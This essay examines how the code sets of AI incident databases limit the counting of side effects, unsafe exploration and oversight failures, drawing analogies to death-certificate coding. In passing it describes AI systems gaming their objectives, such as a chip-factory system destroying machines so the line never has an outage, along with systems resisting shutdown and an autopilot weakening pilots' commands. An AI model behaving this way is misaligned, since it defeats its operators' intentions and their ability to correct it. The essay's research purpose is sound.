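# How incident taxonomy code sets determine which AI safety problems can be recorded

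## Incident records, codes and three safety problems

An AI incident database catalogues events in which an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Aviation keeps similar records. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that AI developers kept making the same mistakes because they had no such "collective memory", and presented the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a remedy. The database then held more than 1,000 reports. Its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*.

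People often want to count the incidents in such a collection, but somebody must first read each one and assign it codes such as "financial harm" or "facial recognition". The counts then give a picture of what goes wrong with AI. Harmful side effects, unsafe exploration and failure of oversight rarely appear in these counts under their own names, although AI safety researchers have discussed them for at least a decade. These failures may be rare, but the counts also depend on which codes the form's designers included, because coders can record only what the form has room for.

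### From a press report to an incident record

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) strictly separates reports, which are evidence, from incident records, which are the editors' accounts of events. A submitter first enters a report's address, title, author, dates and full text, and marks it as documenting either an incident or an "issue", meaning a hazard that has not yet led to a qualifying event. If the event already has an incident record, the new report is added to it. If not, an editor creates one with a cautious title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. When a local paper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the database gains two reports but only one incident.

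Editors apply a but-for test, excluding an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They also look for harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, or for near harm, which normally requires a rescue from outside the system. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard was built in. This limits the evidence about oversight, since a last-minute human intervention can leave a record but a successful automatic one generally doesn't. Editors also presume against including benchmark failures and errors that never leave testing, though a concrete harmful event can overcome the presumption.

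This procedure does not require an editor to say why the system failed. The description covers AI's role in prose, so causes can be counted only after someone applies a code set to the records.

### Several code sets, none of them official

A code set is the full list of questions and permitted answers that coders may attach to an incident record. The AI Incident Database (AIID) calls it a taxonomy and deliberately hosts several. McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the AIID does not offer "one canonical source of truth" and that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. That post introduced the first code set, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The AIID's *List of taxonomies* now shows three as applied: CSET's second version (CSETv1); Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF);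 and one adapted from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks drawn from many sources. The database accepts only code sets that meet a standard of quality and completeness, but contributors remain responsible for their own.

Most of those contributors are outsiders, but McGregor, the executive director of the AI Incident Database (AIID), contributed to GMF, which Nikiforos Pittaras maintains. Even so, the AIID's *About* page lists the people who edit incidents separately from those who supply taxonomies. The classification methods also differ, with two annotators classifying each incident independently at CSET and an automated process producing the MIT classifications.

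Coding is also optional for the CSET and GMF sets, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that the database then held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF classifications. A tally from either set therefore covered a minority of the records, and the records were a selection from what the press had noticed.

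### What a form can hold

A *field* is a question that coders answer for each incident, and a *code* is one permitted answer. The AI Incident Database's page for CSET's first code set, *CSETv0*, lists "Harm type" as a field, with codes that include "Financial harm" and "Psychological harm".

Some fields have a closed list of codes. For "Level of autonomy", a CSETv0 coder must choose high, medium, low or unclear. Other fields take open tags. In the same code set, "AI tools and techniques used" accepts any words that describe the hardware and software. GMF also uses tags for the technical causes of failure, as the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows. A closed list keeps answers comparable, but coders must record an unforeseen failure under the nearest code or a residual one such as "unclear". Open tags avoid this problem, but two coders may file the same failure under different words.

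Fields also differ in how many answers they accept. A self-driving car perceives, decides and acts, so a coder can give it all three codes under "Relevant AI functions" in CSETv0, and that field has about twice as many answers as there are incidents. The "Entity" field on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives the main cause as AI, human or other, and accepts only one answer per incident. If a machine errs and the person watching it fails to step in, the coder must attribute the event to either the machine or the person, although the combination made it an oversight failure.

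The most important distinction is between codes for harm and codes for cause. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. The harm is physical injury, whether the robot's objective left pedestrians out, rain obscured its camera, or a remote operator had no working way to stop it. CSETv0 has a "Harm type" field for the injury and a separate field, "Causative factors within AI system", for the cause. Side effects, unsafe exploration and failed oversight are causes, so nobody can count them using a list of harms, however detailed it is.

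Some codes record circumstances related to an incident's cause, but not the cause itself. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists three levels of autonomy, which describe how much human oversight there was at the time of the incident. They range from a system with no simultaneous human oversight to one whose suggestions a person must actively accept. At the middle level, a person actively observes the system and can override it in real time. The code is the same whether that person stepped in immediately or too late.

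### The three problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) presents side effects, exploration and oversight as research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. The paper's other two problems are reward hacking, in which a system games its measure of success, and distributional shift, in which conditions differ from those of training. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Such a robot might learn by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more.

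A *side effect* is harm that a system does, while pursuing its objective, to something the objective leaves out. The robot knocks over a vase because the direct route is quicker. Its reward depends only on cleaning, so breaking the vase doesn't lower the reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the office also contains electrical sockets, walls and much else, and no one can list all of it in advance. The designer really wanted the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". The robot does still clean the office, whereas in reward hacking it might cover the mess or disable its own vision, and collect the reward without cleaning anything.

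Even measuring a side effect takes some care. One could penalise a robot for the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues reject this as naive because the world also changes by itself and through other people's actions, and a robot minimising that distance would resist those changes too. A better comparison is with what would have happened had the robot stayed passive, but passivity is also hard to define, since suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box is not passive. Calling a harm a side effect requires some knowledge of the system's objective and of what would have happened otherwise.

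*Unsafe exploration* is harm caused by actions that a learning system tries in order to find out what they do. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not experiment with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. All autonomous learning agents need to explore to some extent, and common methods pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, without trying to avoid dangerous ones. A robot helicopter's crash counts as unsafe exploration if the helicopter was trying out a manoeuvre to learn its effects, but not if a gust caused the crash, even though the wreckage may look much the same.

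*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses *oversight* more narrowly than everyday speech does. Its problem of "scalable oversight" arises when the designer knows how to judge the system's work but cannot practically do so often. A user who spent hours inspecting an office could say whether a cleaning robot had done well. Training requires far more frequent judgments, so the designer relies on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a mess under the rug then passes inspection. This problem does not cover an operator who fails to pay attention. An incident coder needs a wider term, so *oversight failure* here means that the people or mechanisms meant to monitor, correct or stop a system do not do so in time, as when a night guard sleeps through an alarm. The paper's formulation alone would be a poor guide to what an oversight code should cover, because it leaves out such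 events.

The three problems also overlap. A simpler check used in place of full inspection may miss side effects that a careful inspector would have penalised. Asking a human to approve risky exploratory actions fails if there are too many or they come too fast to judge. One accident can therefore be an instance of two problems, but a field that allows one answer can record only one of them.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

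*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) soon sorted these problems into two larger groups, using a formal test. Its agents move around small grids and receive a visible reward, *R*. A second function, *R*\*, is hidden from the agent and scores what the designers want. A problem is one of specification if *R* and *R*\* differ, and one of robustness if they are identical but the agent still does badly. In the side-effects grid, the agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. If it takes the shorter route, it pushes a box into a place from which it cannot bring it back. *R* deducts nothing for this, but *R*\* deducts 5 points if the box is against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner. Side effects are therefore classed as a specification problem, and safe exploration is classed under robustness.

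A year later, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed dividing safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Their proposal appeared in the first post of DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced and quoted in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. They offered the division as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research" and expected their views to evolve. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), adopted the scheme and listed the problems in each group. On its page, specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation.

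| Problem | Amodei and colleagues | Leike and colleagues | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Wrong objective | Specification | Specification |
| Unsafe exploration | Trouble in the learning process | Robustness | Robustness |
| Oversight failure | Objective too costly to check often (scalable oversight) | Specification (safe interruptibility, absent supervisor) | Assurance (monitoring, interruptibility) |

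Oversight is the only row whose category changes. Interruptibility, the problem of building a system that does not resist being switched off, was classed as specification in 2017 and as assurance in 2019. Scalable oversight is missing from the workshop's list, at least under that name. The categories are also broad. Specification includes reward hacking, fairness and side effects, so a biased hiring tool and a vase broken as a side effect could receive the same label.

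The grouping matters for incident counts because CSET adopted it and used the three names as codes for cause in its first code set. In a series of introductory briefs, CSET described assurance as making sure that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, but set aside the question of how to train those operators to work with it. On that reading, a badly trained supervisor is not part of the technical problem, even though such a supervisor may well have caused an accident.

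### Learning agents and newspaper stories

The three problems come from research on machines whose reward, training and range of actions the researcher can inspect. Amodei and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning agents and supervised learning systems, and noted that some of their problems make sense only for reinforcement learning agents. Incident coders, by contrast, work from press reports. Paeth and colleagues, who edit such reports, stress that they often can't get facts about the system, and that nobody can recover some of those facts because the logs no longer exist. Reports of accidents involving the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical detail needed to tell one cause from another. Similarly, a journalist who reports that a robot broke a vase will seldom mention whether the robot was exploring at the time or what its reward left out.

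It is reasonable to expect some of these failures to be rare in public. Engineers can often hard-code a robot to avoid the few catastrophes they foresee, and they commonly train robots in simulation, where a bad experiment hurts nobody. Harmful exploration that stays in the laboratory would not normally enter the AIID anyway. Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records is no evidence that a sector or country has no incidents, and that counts are not safety rates unless one also knows how much the systems were used. Their warning is about which events reach the database, but information can also be lost afterwards, when a coder looks for the right code and the list does not contain it. A low count of side effects, unsafe exploration or failed oversight could therefore mean either that few such incidents occurred or that the list lacked codes for them.

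## How a missing code lowers a count

### The recording chain

Before a failure can appear in a tally, editors must admit the event to the database, the reports must describe the failure well enough for a reader to recognise it, and a coder must assign the right code. Events drop out at each step. For a failure of type *k*, the count to expect is

*R*ₖ = *N*ₖ × *a*ₖ × *d*ₖ × *c*ₖ

Here *N*ₖ is the number of such events in the world, and *a*ₖ is the chance that one of them enters the database. For an event in the database, *d*ₖ is the chance that its reports describe the failure, and *c*ₖ is the chance that the coder then assigns *k*. These chances multiply, so if they are one in ten, one half and one half, a thousand events produce a count of 25. If the code set has no code for *k*, *c*ₖ and the count are both zero, however many events there were.

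The formula does not account for events that coders wrongly assign to *k*. These mistakes matter most for rare failures, where a few of them can outnumber the true cases.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, divide the early part of the chain more finely, noting that raw counts combine the tendency to report incidents, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per use. The scale of use multiplied by the frequency of harm per use gives *N*ₖ, while reporting is part of *a*ₖ. Coding losses lower the count further.

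If the losses were the same for every kind of failure, the total would be too low, but the ranking would be about right. But *d*ₖ probably varies a great deal. A reporter can discover a distracted safety driver more easily than a gap in a reward function. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, acknowledge that outsiders seldom know an incident's exact causes.

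### No field for causes

Some code sets have fields only for what happened, where, and to whom. Because these sets have no field for causes, *c*ₖ is zero for side effects, unsafe exploration and oversight failure.

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields of three public databases: the AIID, which then used CSET's code set; the AIAAIC Repository; and Where in the World is AI?, which maps helpful systems as well as harmful ones. They distinguish "phenotypical" categories, which describe how an incident looks, from "genotypical" ones, which describe what produced it. In the delivery robot example, the collision is phenotypical and the objective that left pedestrians out is genotypical. Turri and Dzombak found that existing code sets concentrated on sector and location and missed critical information about causes, impacts and responses. Their table slightly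 understates what the AIID recorded, since it omits CSETv0's field for causative factors. But the AIID's own editors wrote in *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms* that the database "still lacks a rigorous technical taxonomy".

Turri and Dzombak want to keep the observable categories. They point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which holds more than a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and others, as a model of how rigorously coding what people saw can help analysts find causes. They think analyzing the causes of AI incidents may also need a system's inputs and outputs, its training and testing data, or its model weights.

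Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, still lists working out causes from observable characteristics as a problem, and suggests a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports and an anonymous channel for engineers. These measures would raise *d*ₖ, whereas a new field for causes would raise *c*ₖ. Because *d*ₖ and *c*ₖ are multiplied, raising only one of them might achieve very little.

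Accident investigators have a similar problem with their manuals. Each manual rests on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, and investigators tend to report causes that reflect those assumptions. Safety researchers call this "what you look for is what you find", and add the corollary "what you find is what you fix", because organisations typically try to correct the causes that investigators report. A code set with no code for unsafe exploration could therefore affect safety work as well as statistics.

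*Learning from accident investigations* (2010), an interview-based comparison across countries, concluded that an investigation board's structure, mandate and traditions also influence what it finds, and that a broader mandate makes it easier to examine an accident from several perspectives. Still, an investigator who doubts the manual can usually go back to the wreckage or the witnesses, while an incident coder generally has only the press reports and the list of codes.

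### Counting one failure as another

A code set can have a field for causes and still give no usable count of a particular cause. One reason is *absorption*, in which coders file a failure under a broader or neighbouring code because it has none of its own. This happens in statistics on drug deaths, which rely on the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The tenth revision, ICD-10, has separate codes for heroin and methadone, but fentanyl and tramadol share a code, as *Automatic Identification of Individual Drugs in Death Certificates* explains. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* gives another example, a single category for oxycodone, codeine, hydrocodone, oxymorphone and morphine. These shared codes give a total for the group but do not identify the drug.

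A code for "specification" would combine side effects with reward hacking in the same way. But its total would at least be an upper limit on the number of side effects coders recognised, as long as they filed all of them under that code.

*Scattering* is the opposite, where one kind of failure is split across several codes. Oversight failures might be recorded under "operator error", "poor interface", "no emergency stop" or "inadequate monitoring", depending on what the report emphasises. If 40 of them were spread evenly over these four codes, each code would show ten, and another kind of failure with 15 records under a single code would look more common. Adding the four totals would only partly correct this, because some operator errors have nothing to do with oversight and, if the field accepts several answers, one incident may be counted twice.

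A failure that has a suitable code can still go uncounted in most of its incidents under a *single-answer rule*, which allows only one code per incident. When several things went wrong, the coder will probably choose the one the reports emphasize most. A gap in the objective is harder to describe and blame than a drunk operator or a broken sensor, so side effects are likely to be undercounted even when the coder knows about them.

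Finally, there are *residual codes* such as "other" and "unclear". "Other" implies that the coder knew the cause but found no code for it, which is a loss at *c*ₖ, while "unclear" implies that the reports did not explain the cause, which is a loss at *d*ₖ. Some forms merge the two, so readers can't tell from the tally whether the remedy is a longer list or better reports. A large "other" count is still useful because it is a sign that the list may be incomplete. Absorption leaves no such sign, because every incident appears to have a proper code.

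### One set of incidents, three counts

In this invented example, a database contains 1,000 incidents, of which 60 are side effects. For 40 of those 60, the reports include enough detail about the system's task for a careful reader to recognise a side effect. For the other 20, the reports mention only the damage. Three teams each code all 1,000 incidents, using different code sets.

Code set A has one field for causes, which accepts a single broad code such as "wrong objective". The coders put all 40 recognisable side effects under "wrong objective", together with 110 incidents of other kinds, so the tally shows 150 wrong objectives and no side effects.

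Code set B has a "side effect" code but also accepts only one answer per incident. In 15 of the 40 incidents, a person failed to intervene, and the coders choose "human error". In another ten, a sensor also malfunctioned, and they choose "perception failure". That leaves 15 incidents coded as side effects.

Code set C has the same detailed codes, defines them, and accepts several answers, so the coders can record the human error and the side effect together. They overlook four of the 40 and count 36.

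| Code set | Field for causes | Side effects counted | Where the rest of the 40 went | *c*ₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Broad codes, one answer | 0 | 40 under "wrong objective" | 0 |
| B | Detailed codes, one answer | 15 | 15 under "human error", 10 under "perception failure" | 0.375 |
| C | Detailed codes, several answers | 36 | 4 overlooked | 0.9 |

The incidents, the reports and *d*ₖ (two thirds) are the same throughout, but side effects make up 0%, 1.5% or 3.6% of the database, depending on the form. Even the highest figure is well below the true 6%, because no code set can recover the 20 incidents whose reports describe only the damage.

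The ranking can also change. Suppose 30 more incidents involved only perception failures, and the coders coded all of them correctly. Perception failures then played a part in 40 incidents and side effects in 60. Under code set B, coders would record 40 perception failures and 15 side effects, so perception failures would appear more than twice as common as side effects, even though they were less common.

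### Structural zeros and observed zeros

A *structural zero* is a count of zero that is certain before anyone reads a report, because the code does not exist. An *observed zero* is a count of zero for a code that does exist, where coders looked for incidents that fit it and found none.

An observed zero is evidence about how many side effects the database holds, and with a few assumptions one can calculate how strong it is. Under code set C, an admitted side effect has a 0.6 chance of being counted (two thirds times 0.9). If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that the coders miss all *n* side effects is 0.4ⁿ. For four side effects this is about 2.6%, so a zero would make it unlikely that the database held four or more. Under code set B, each side effect has only a 0.25 chance of being counted, so the coders would miss all four about 32% of the time. The chance of missing every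 side effect falls below 5% only when there are at least 11. Under code set A, the count is always zero, whether the database holds no side effects or 60, so a structural zero is no evidence of how many there are.

The same distinction affects attempts to correct a low count. If someone recodes a sample and estimates that code set B catches a quarter of the admitted side effects, they can multiply its count of 15 by four to get back to 60. Code set A's count can't be corrected this way because any multiple of zero is still zero. Mengesha and colleagues treat incident databases as a source of hard lower bounds, since the true harm cannot be smaller than what people have already recorded. A structural zero is also a lower bound, but it is useless because a count can never be below zero anyway.

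Even an observed zero shows only that the database contains no such incident. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AIID's self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The AIID had no incident in 54% of the months compared, although California received at least one collision report in every month. Some of this difference is deliberate, because the AIID was not meant to list every minor collision. Abraham and colleagues accordingly label months without an AIID incident "No Evidenced Occurrence".

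When a missing code produces a structural zero, researchers can still find the incidents by reading the free text, because the missing code affects only *c*ₖ and the reports remain in the database. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, did this for harm to workers after finding that the AIID had no direct way to filter for it. Ledford downloaded 3,545 reports on 721 incidents and searched them for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". The search found 126 incidents, but after reading the reports Ledford accepted only 57 as labour-related. One of the risk categories Ledford then devised was "no human override", which is close to an oversight failure.

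That method takes a lot of work, and the choice of search terms affects the result. All six incidents that Ledford found by searching for "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" were. A search for side effects would be harder still, because hardly any journalists use the term.

Language models may reduce the work of reading the reports. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a script in which a model compares a precisely worded question with the incident reports. For conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, the script found two matching AIID incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Reading the text also showed that a single record can cover many harms, since the 12 incidents represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. But neither a person nor a model can find what the reports leave out, so in the invented example, rereading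 could raise code set A's count from zero to at most 40.

### Medical error on death certificates

Medicine has already had a public argument about a missing code. Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, pointed out that the official US ranking of causes of death comes from death certificate statistics, which require an ICD code for each cause. Causes without a code, such as human and system factors, "are not captured". They described a young woman who had recovered well from a transplant and later had a procedure to drain fluid from around her heart. The needle grazed her liver and damaged a blood vessel, which later ruptured and killed her. Her death certificate listed the cause as cardiovascular.

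Makary and Daniel then tried to estimate how many such deaths the statistics were missing. They averaged four earlier estimates of the share of hospital admissions that end in a preventable death, got 0.71%, and applied that rate to the 35.4 million US admissions in 2013. The result was 251,454 deaths a year, enough to make medical error the third leading cause of death.

In *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) thought this number was very likely wrong. Makary and Daniel's article had no new data and used no formal method to combine the existing data. Most of the underlying studies were designed to measure harm and had no procedure for deciding whether an error had caused a death. For instance, a patient dying of sepsis may get a rash from the wrong antibiotic and then die of the sepsis anyway. Three of the four studies were based on only 14, 12 and nine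 deaths. One sampled only patients on Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people, yet Makary and Daniel applied its rate to all admissions, about a tenth of which are for births. Doctors asked to review hospital deaths and judge directly which were preventable have usually put the share between 1% and 3%. The largest and most recent of those reviews found 3.6%, which would mean about 25,000 deaths a year, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's figure.

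This objection to the estimate seems decisive, but it doesn't address the complaint about codes. That complaint is weakened by the fact that ICD-10 does have codes in this area. Makary and Daniel conceded that a few codes, such as those for overdoses, allow a reader to infer an error. Oura (2021), in *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data*, used a much longer list of codes for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care, whether avoidable or not. Of the 2.8 million US deaths in 2018, 4,620 had one of these codes recorded as the underlying cause. The figure rose to 32,226 when Oura included the contributing causes listed on death certificates.

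The code exists, but the single-answer rule removes about six sevenths of the deaths that carry it from the count. Most of those deaths involved complications of a procedure with no recorded mishap. The codes for medical and surgical "misadventure", which come closest to error, were recorded as the underlying cause of only 87 deaths. Oura takes the low totals as indirect evidence that certificates miss many adverse events, but the data cannot show how many.

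The clearest evidence that codes affect counts comes from a change in classification. Sunshine, Meo and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Adverse Effects of Medical Treatment With Mortality*, sorted US deaths from medical treatment by type. Recorded deaths from medical devices were nearly absent in the 1990s, when the country still used ICD-9, but made up a stable share of the total after it changed to ICD-10 in 1999. The new codes are a much more likely explanation than a sudden increase in the danger of devices.

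Only the part of Makary and Daniel's argument about recording therefore holds up. Death statistics cannot count causes that there is no way to record on a death certificate, and they undercount causes when only one can be counted per death. The mistake was to infer a very large hidden number from a gap in the codes, which is compatible with almost any number. It would be the same mistake to argue that side effects must be common among AI incidents because no code set counts them.

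Shojania and Dixon-Woods also doubted that error belongs in a ranking of causes of death. Heart disease and suicide have fairly clear boundaries, whereas definitions of error keep changing and an error is seldom the sole cause of a death. They also warned against adding up the deaths attributed to each kind of error, because a patient may suffer several errors and the same death would then be counted more than once. Oversight failure also has loose boundaries and often accompanies another fault, so it may fit better in a field of its own than in a list of alternative causes. Makary and Daniel proposed a similar extra field on death certificates to record whether a preventable complication of medical care had contributed to the death. They cited an early trial in which hospitals asked physicians, immediately after a death, whether it might have been preventable, and 89% responded.

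## The two CSET code sets: from three broad causes to none

CSET wrote two code sets for the AI Incident Database (AIID). The first, CSETv0, has 28 fields, including a cause field with three broad codes. It groups side effects, unsafe exploration and oversight failures into wider categories, so they can't be counted separately. The second, CSETv1, has nearly 60 fields but none for causes, so the counts for these three problems are always zero, however often they occur.

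### Three causes for 100 incidents

When McGregor announced CSETv0 in July 2021, CSET had already applied it to every incident in the database. A changing group of Georgetown students did the coding, which, according to the AI Incident Database, went through several stages of review and audit to keep it consistent. The published tallies cover 100 incidents. In the field for deaths, for instance, 92 are marked "false" and eight "true".

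The field for causes is "Causative factors within AI system". The AI Incident Database gives these definitions and tallies for it:

| Code | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc" | 45 |
| Robustness | The system "operated unsafely because of features or changes in its environment", or in its inputs | 35 |
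| Assurance | The system "could not be adequately monitored or controlled during operation" | 16 |
| Unknown/unclear | No definition | 22 |

The tallies add up to 118, so coders must have given some incidents more than one code. If they gave every incident at least one code and used "unclear" only on its own, the 18 extra codes came from between nine incidents (if each had all three causes) and 18 (if each had two). CSETv0 therefore let coders record more than one cause for an incident, such as both a badly chosen objective and a system that nobody could control.

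Its weakness is that each of the three safety problems falls under a parent code and none has its own. *AI Accidents*, a CSET policy brief (Arnold and Toner, 2021), explains the three causes with invented scenarios that show how this happens. In one, a power company's software runs its plants for profit. During a heat wave it changes their output so rapidly that dozens of turbines break, because its algorithm takes no account of wear. This is a side effect in the strict sense, because the software earned the profits it was meant to and damaged something its objective left out. Another scenario is an example of reward hacking. The managers of a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line, and it destroys the machines that make the chips, so the packaging line never starts and can't have an outage. Both scenarios illustrate specification failures, so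 a coder would give them the same code.

Arnold and Toner define a specification failure as a system pursuing something subtly different from what people intended, which leads to "unexpected behaviors or side effects". The definition in CSETv0 omits those words and is also broader, because it refers to the system's behaviour rather than its goal. Malfunctions are rarely what the designer intended. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian in heavy rain has a robustness problem, but its behaviour doesn't match anyone's true intentions either, so a coder who applies the definition literally could choose both codes. This may partly explain why specification is the most common code, although the tallies aren't enough to confirm it.

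### Upper limits without lower ones

If the coders filed every side effect they recognised under specification, they recognised side effects in at most 45 incidents. They may have recognised none, because all 45 incidents could have involved reward hacking or some other mismatch with people's intentions. The same reasoning gives 0 to 35 incidents for unsafe exploration and 0 to 16 for oversight failure. The 22 unclear incidents could have had any of these causes, so including them raises each upper limit by up to 22.

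| Problem | Parent code | Possible incidents | With unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Specification | 0 to 45 | 0 to 67 |
| Unsafe exploration | Robustness | 0 to 35 | 0 to 57 |
| Oversight failure | Assurance | 0 to 16 | 0 to 38 |

Because there are 100 incidents, these numbers are also percentages. The ranges are too wide to show which problem was most common. There could have been 45 side effects and no oversight failures, or 16 oversight failures and no side effects. Ranking the problems by the midpoint of each range would only repeat the order of the parent tallies, since each midpoint is half of a parent tally.

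Even the upper limits depend on coders having chosen the expected parent code, which is doubtful for exploration. Leike and colleagues put exploration under robustness because their test was whether an agent did badly even though its reward was correct. CSETv0 instead defines robustness by the environment and the inputs. Suppose a warehouse robot learning to stack crates drops one to find out what happens and injures a worker. The environment hasn't changed and the sensors work normally, so the danger comes from the robot's own choice of action, and a coder might reasonably call this a specification failure. Arnold and Toner's robustness scenarios wouldn't have helped, since they involve unfamiliar conditions, bad data and deliberate deception, but no system that experiments. If coders might have used any of the three causes, unsafe exploration could account for up to 78 incidents, every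 incident they didn't mark as unclear.

A number anywhere near that is very unlikely, judging by the tags coders could use to record the techniques behind each system. The most common tag is machine learning, with 19 incidents, and the next four have five or six each. Reinforcement learning isn't among these five, so at most five incidents can have that tag. This is weak evidence, because press reports often leave out the technique, but it suggests that few of the 100 incidents involved a system learning by trial and error. It is better evidence about exploration than the robustness tally is.

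No such check exists for side effects. The intent field doesn't provide one, because a side effect can fit either of the descriptions that coders had to separate, which were accidents, in which the system acted unexpectedly, and harm that was "deliberate or expected". A navigation app that sends lorries through a quiet village may be doing what its makers expected, while the harm to the villagers lies outside its objective. Coders recorded 72 accidents, four deliberate or expected cases and 24 unclear ones.

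### Is "assurance" an oversight code?

Arnold and Toner's assurance category includes much of what a safety investigator would call failed oversight. It covers systems too complex to test exhaustively or to understand, poor interfaces, people who trust a system too much to watch it carefully, and systems that act too fast for anyone to step in. In one scenario, a tanker's captains have begun to skip the human lookout because the ship's vision system is so good, and the ship hits debris that the system missed. In another, hospital dispatchers watch their software send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens but don't intervene, because its odd decisions have always turned out well before. In a third, pilots try to intervene, but the autopilot weakens their commands.

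All three are oversight failures in the sense used here, so a coder who had read the brief could have used "assurance" as an oversight code. But CSETv0 defines an assurance failure as one in which the system *could not* be adequately monitored or controlled, and the dispatchers could have overruled their software but chose not to. The field's title also limits it to factors "within AI system", and CSET's introductory briefs had set aside the training of operators. A coder who took the wording literally would code whatever made the software misroute the ambulances and leave out the dispatchers' decision not to overrule it.

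The tallies don't show which reading the students followed. If they followed the literal one, some oversight failures are outside the 16 assurance incidents, so 16 is not an upper limit on their number. The code is also too wide, because it can cover a system that is merely opaque. If a bank can't explain why its model refuses loans, that may be an assurance problem even though nobody failed to stop the model in time. "Assurance" is still the closest code to oversight in either CSET code set.

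CSETv0's autonomy field adds some information about the people involved. Coders chose "medium", meaning that a human oversees the system's actions, for 36 incidents, and "low", meaning that a human makes the decision and carries it out, for 14. So in at least 50 incidents a person was in a position to catch a mistake. Another 31 incidents had high autonomy, ten were unclear and nine seem to have no answer. The published totals don't show how many of the 16 assurance incidents had a human overseer, which could be any number from none to all 16, but anyone can download the database and count the overlap. The count would identify incidents in which a person was overseeing a system that was hard to control, but it wouldn't show whether the person had failed.

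The near-miss field has a similar gap, because it has no code for what prevented the harm. Some of the 15 near misses that coders recorded may have been oversight successes, such as a safety driver braking just in time, and others may have been luck.

The coders could not tell whether harm had occurred in 44 incidents, twice as many as the 22 in which they could not identify a cause. This is probably because many incidents involved disputed harms, such as offensive content or unfair treatment, rather than physical injuries. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about such harms, and the second code set covers them at length.

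### Four conditions for an AI harm

CSET developed its AI Harm Framework while annotating about 100 incidents over a year. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents it as a general structure that any organisation could adapt, with CSETv1 as the version for the AIID. An AI harm requires four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. An incident missing any of these can stay in the database but doesn't count as an AI harm.

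Hoffmann and Frase give examples of how an incident can fail the test. American hospitals used a formula for kidney function that adjusted for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients. The formula harmed people, but CSET does not regard a fixed equation as AI. A Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would say this caused the fans or the referee emotional distress, while others would call it a disappointment rather than a harm.

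The framework has two branches because of cases like the second one. *Tangible harm* is material and observable, and CSETv1 limits it to physical injury, financial loss and physical damage. *Intangible harm* usually can't be observed directly. CSETv1 records three kinds: detrimental content such as misinformation or hate speech, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. The entity affected by a tangible harm must be a specific, potentially identifiable victim, but for an intangible harm it need only be a group that can be described, such as people of a particular race.

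CSETv1 also divides tangible harm into levels. Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light because of the sun's angle. If the car injures a pedestrian, the incident is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps aside at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt somebody later. CSETv1 does not divide intangible harm this way, because the reports seldom contain enough detail to tell an event from an issue.

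This is a clear improvement on CSETv0, which offered only "harm caused", "near miss" and "unclear". But CSETv1 still defines a near miss as a case in which randomness, luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. A case where a pedestrian jumps aside therefore gets the same code as one where a bystander pulls an emergency switch, so nobody can use the code to count successful oversight or compare it with failures.

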